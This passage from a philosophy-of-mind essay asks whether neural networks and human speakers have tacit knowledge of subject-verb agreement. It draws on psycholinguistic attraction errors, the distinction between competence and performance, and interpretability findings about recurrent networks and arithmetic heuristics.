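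A critic can object that if tacit knowledge comes in degrees, almost any regularity counts as a little tacit knowledge. The network that memorised all hundred sentences passes a tenth of the tests if the experimenter includes pairs with the same predicate. A power supply has perfect coverage of every rule that a computer follows. If everything that conforms to a rule also has slight tacit knowledge of it, Davies and Budding's distinction between conformity and tacit knowledge seems to disappear.

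The objection shows that no single quantity is enough to grade tacit knowledge, but it does not rule out grading it. The power supply has no specificity, and the list network fails when base and source differ in both respects. An experimenter can also score the same mechanism on rival rules, such as agreement with the nearest noun, and on arbitrary groups of sentences. A high score for the rule of agreement means little unless it clearly exceeds those scores. There is still no exact point at which a network starts to know a rule, and any cut-off would be partly conventional. That seems acceptable, since many useful distinctions in psychology have unclear borders.

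### Speakers who break the rule

A standard that required perfect subject-verb agreement would exclude people. In *Broken Agreement* (1991), Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller asked speakers to repeat and complete beginnings such as "the key to the cabinets". Speakers sometimes continued with a plural verb. They much less often used a singular verb when the subject was plural and the nearby noun was singular. Matthew Wagers, Ellen Lau and Colin Phillips found in 2009 that a nearby plural noun also made a wrong plural verb less disruptive to read.

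Words and their frequencies also affect people's judgments. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Ewa Dąbrowska, in which particular words influenced ordinary speakers' judgments of long-distance dependencies more than they influenced linguists'. Language models likewise make more agreement errors with rare verb forms.

Davies's criterion is about causes, though, so errors do not by themselves show that speakers fail it. A speaker who says "the key to the cabinets are" may have one reliable mechanism for verb agreement but have fed it the wrong noun's number. Wagers, Lau and Phillips favoured an explanation of this sort. If readers in their experiments had mistaken the whole subject for a plural, correct singular verbs should have been harder to read after a plural attractor, but they were not. Kathleen Eberhard, Cooper Cutting and Bock proposed in 2005 that number is a matter of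 degree, and that a plural attractor makes the whole subject slightly plural. If so, speakers' number states are more like the graded states of a network than the two values in a textbook rule.

Nobody can swap these states between two sentences in a speaker's brain, so we do not know whether people would pass the strict test for agreement. If they turned out to have several partial mechanisms, most linguists would conclude that the test was too strict rather than that speakers do not know the rule. That conclusion would be more reasonable, because speakers are the clearest case of what the idea of tacit knowledge was meant to describe.

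### Competence and performance in a network

Another way to keep a strict rule despite errors is to use Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance and attribute the errors to lapses of memory or attention. Independent evidence supports this explanation in people, who often notice and correct their agreement errors and make fewer when they have time to check.

A network has no obvious counterpart to tiredness or distraction. Given the same text, it computes essentially the same probabilities every time. If an investigator could dismiss any wrong answer as a failure of performance, even a network that always made the verb agree with the nearest noun could count as knowing that verbs agree with their subjects. The reply therefore needs evidence from inside the network. An experimenter has to find a mechanism that follows the rule, identify something else that interferes with it,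 and show that removing the interference reduces errors.

Some networks partly meet this condition. When the recurrent network chose the wrong verb, its long-range units nearly always still held the subject's number. If disabling the short-range units, which follow the nearest noun, corrected the verb, we could fairly say that the network had the rule but something else had overridden it. Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar case in logic, where researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the statements can overwhelm it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument that calls apples "institutions" than one that calls them fruits.

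The same defence does not work for the arithmetic heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems the model got wrong had, on average, more relevant heuristic neurons than problems it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The errors therefore seem to come from weaknesses in the same neurons that produce the right answers. They found no separate, accurate subtraction procedure that these neurons were overriding.
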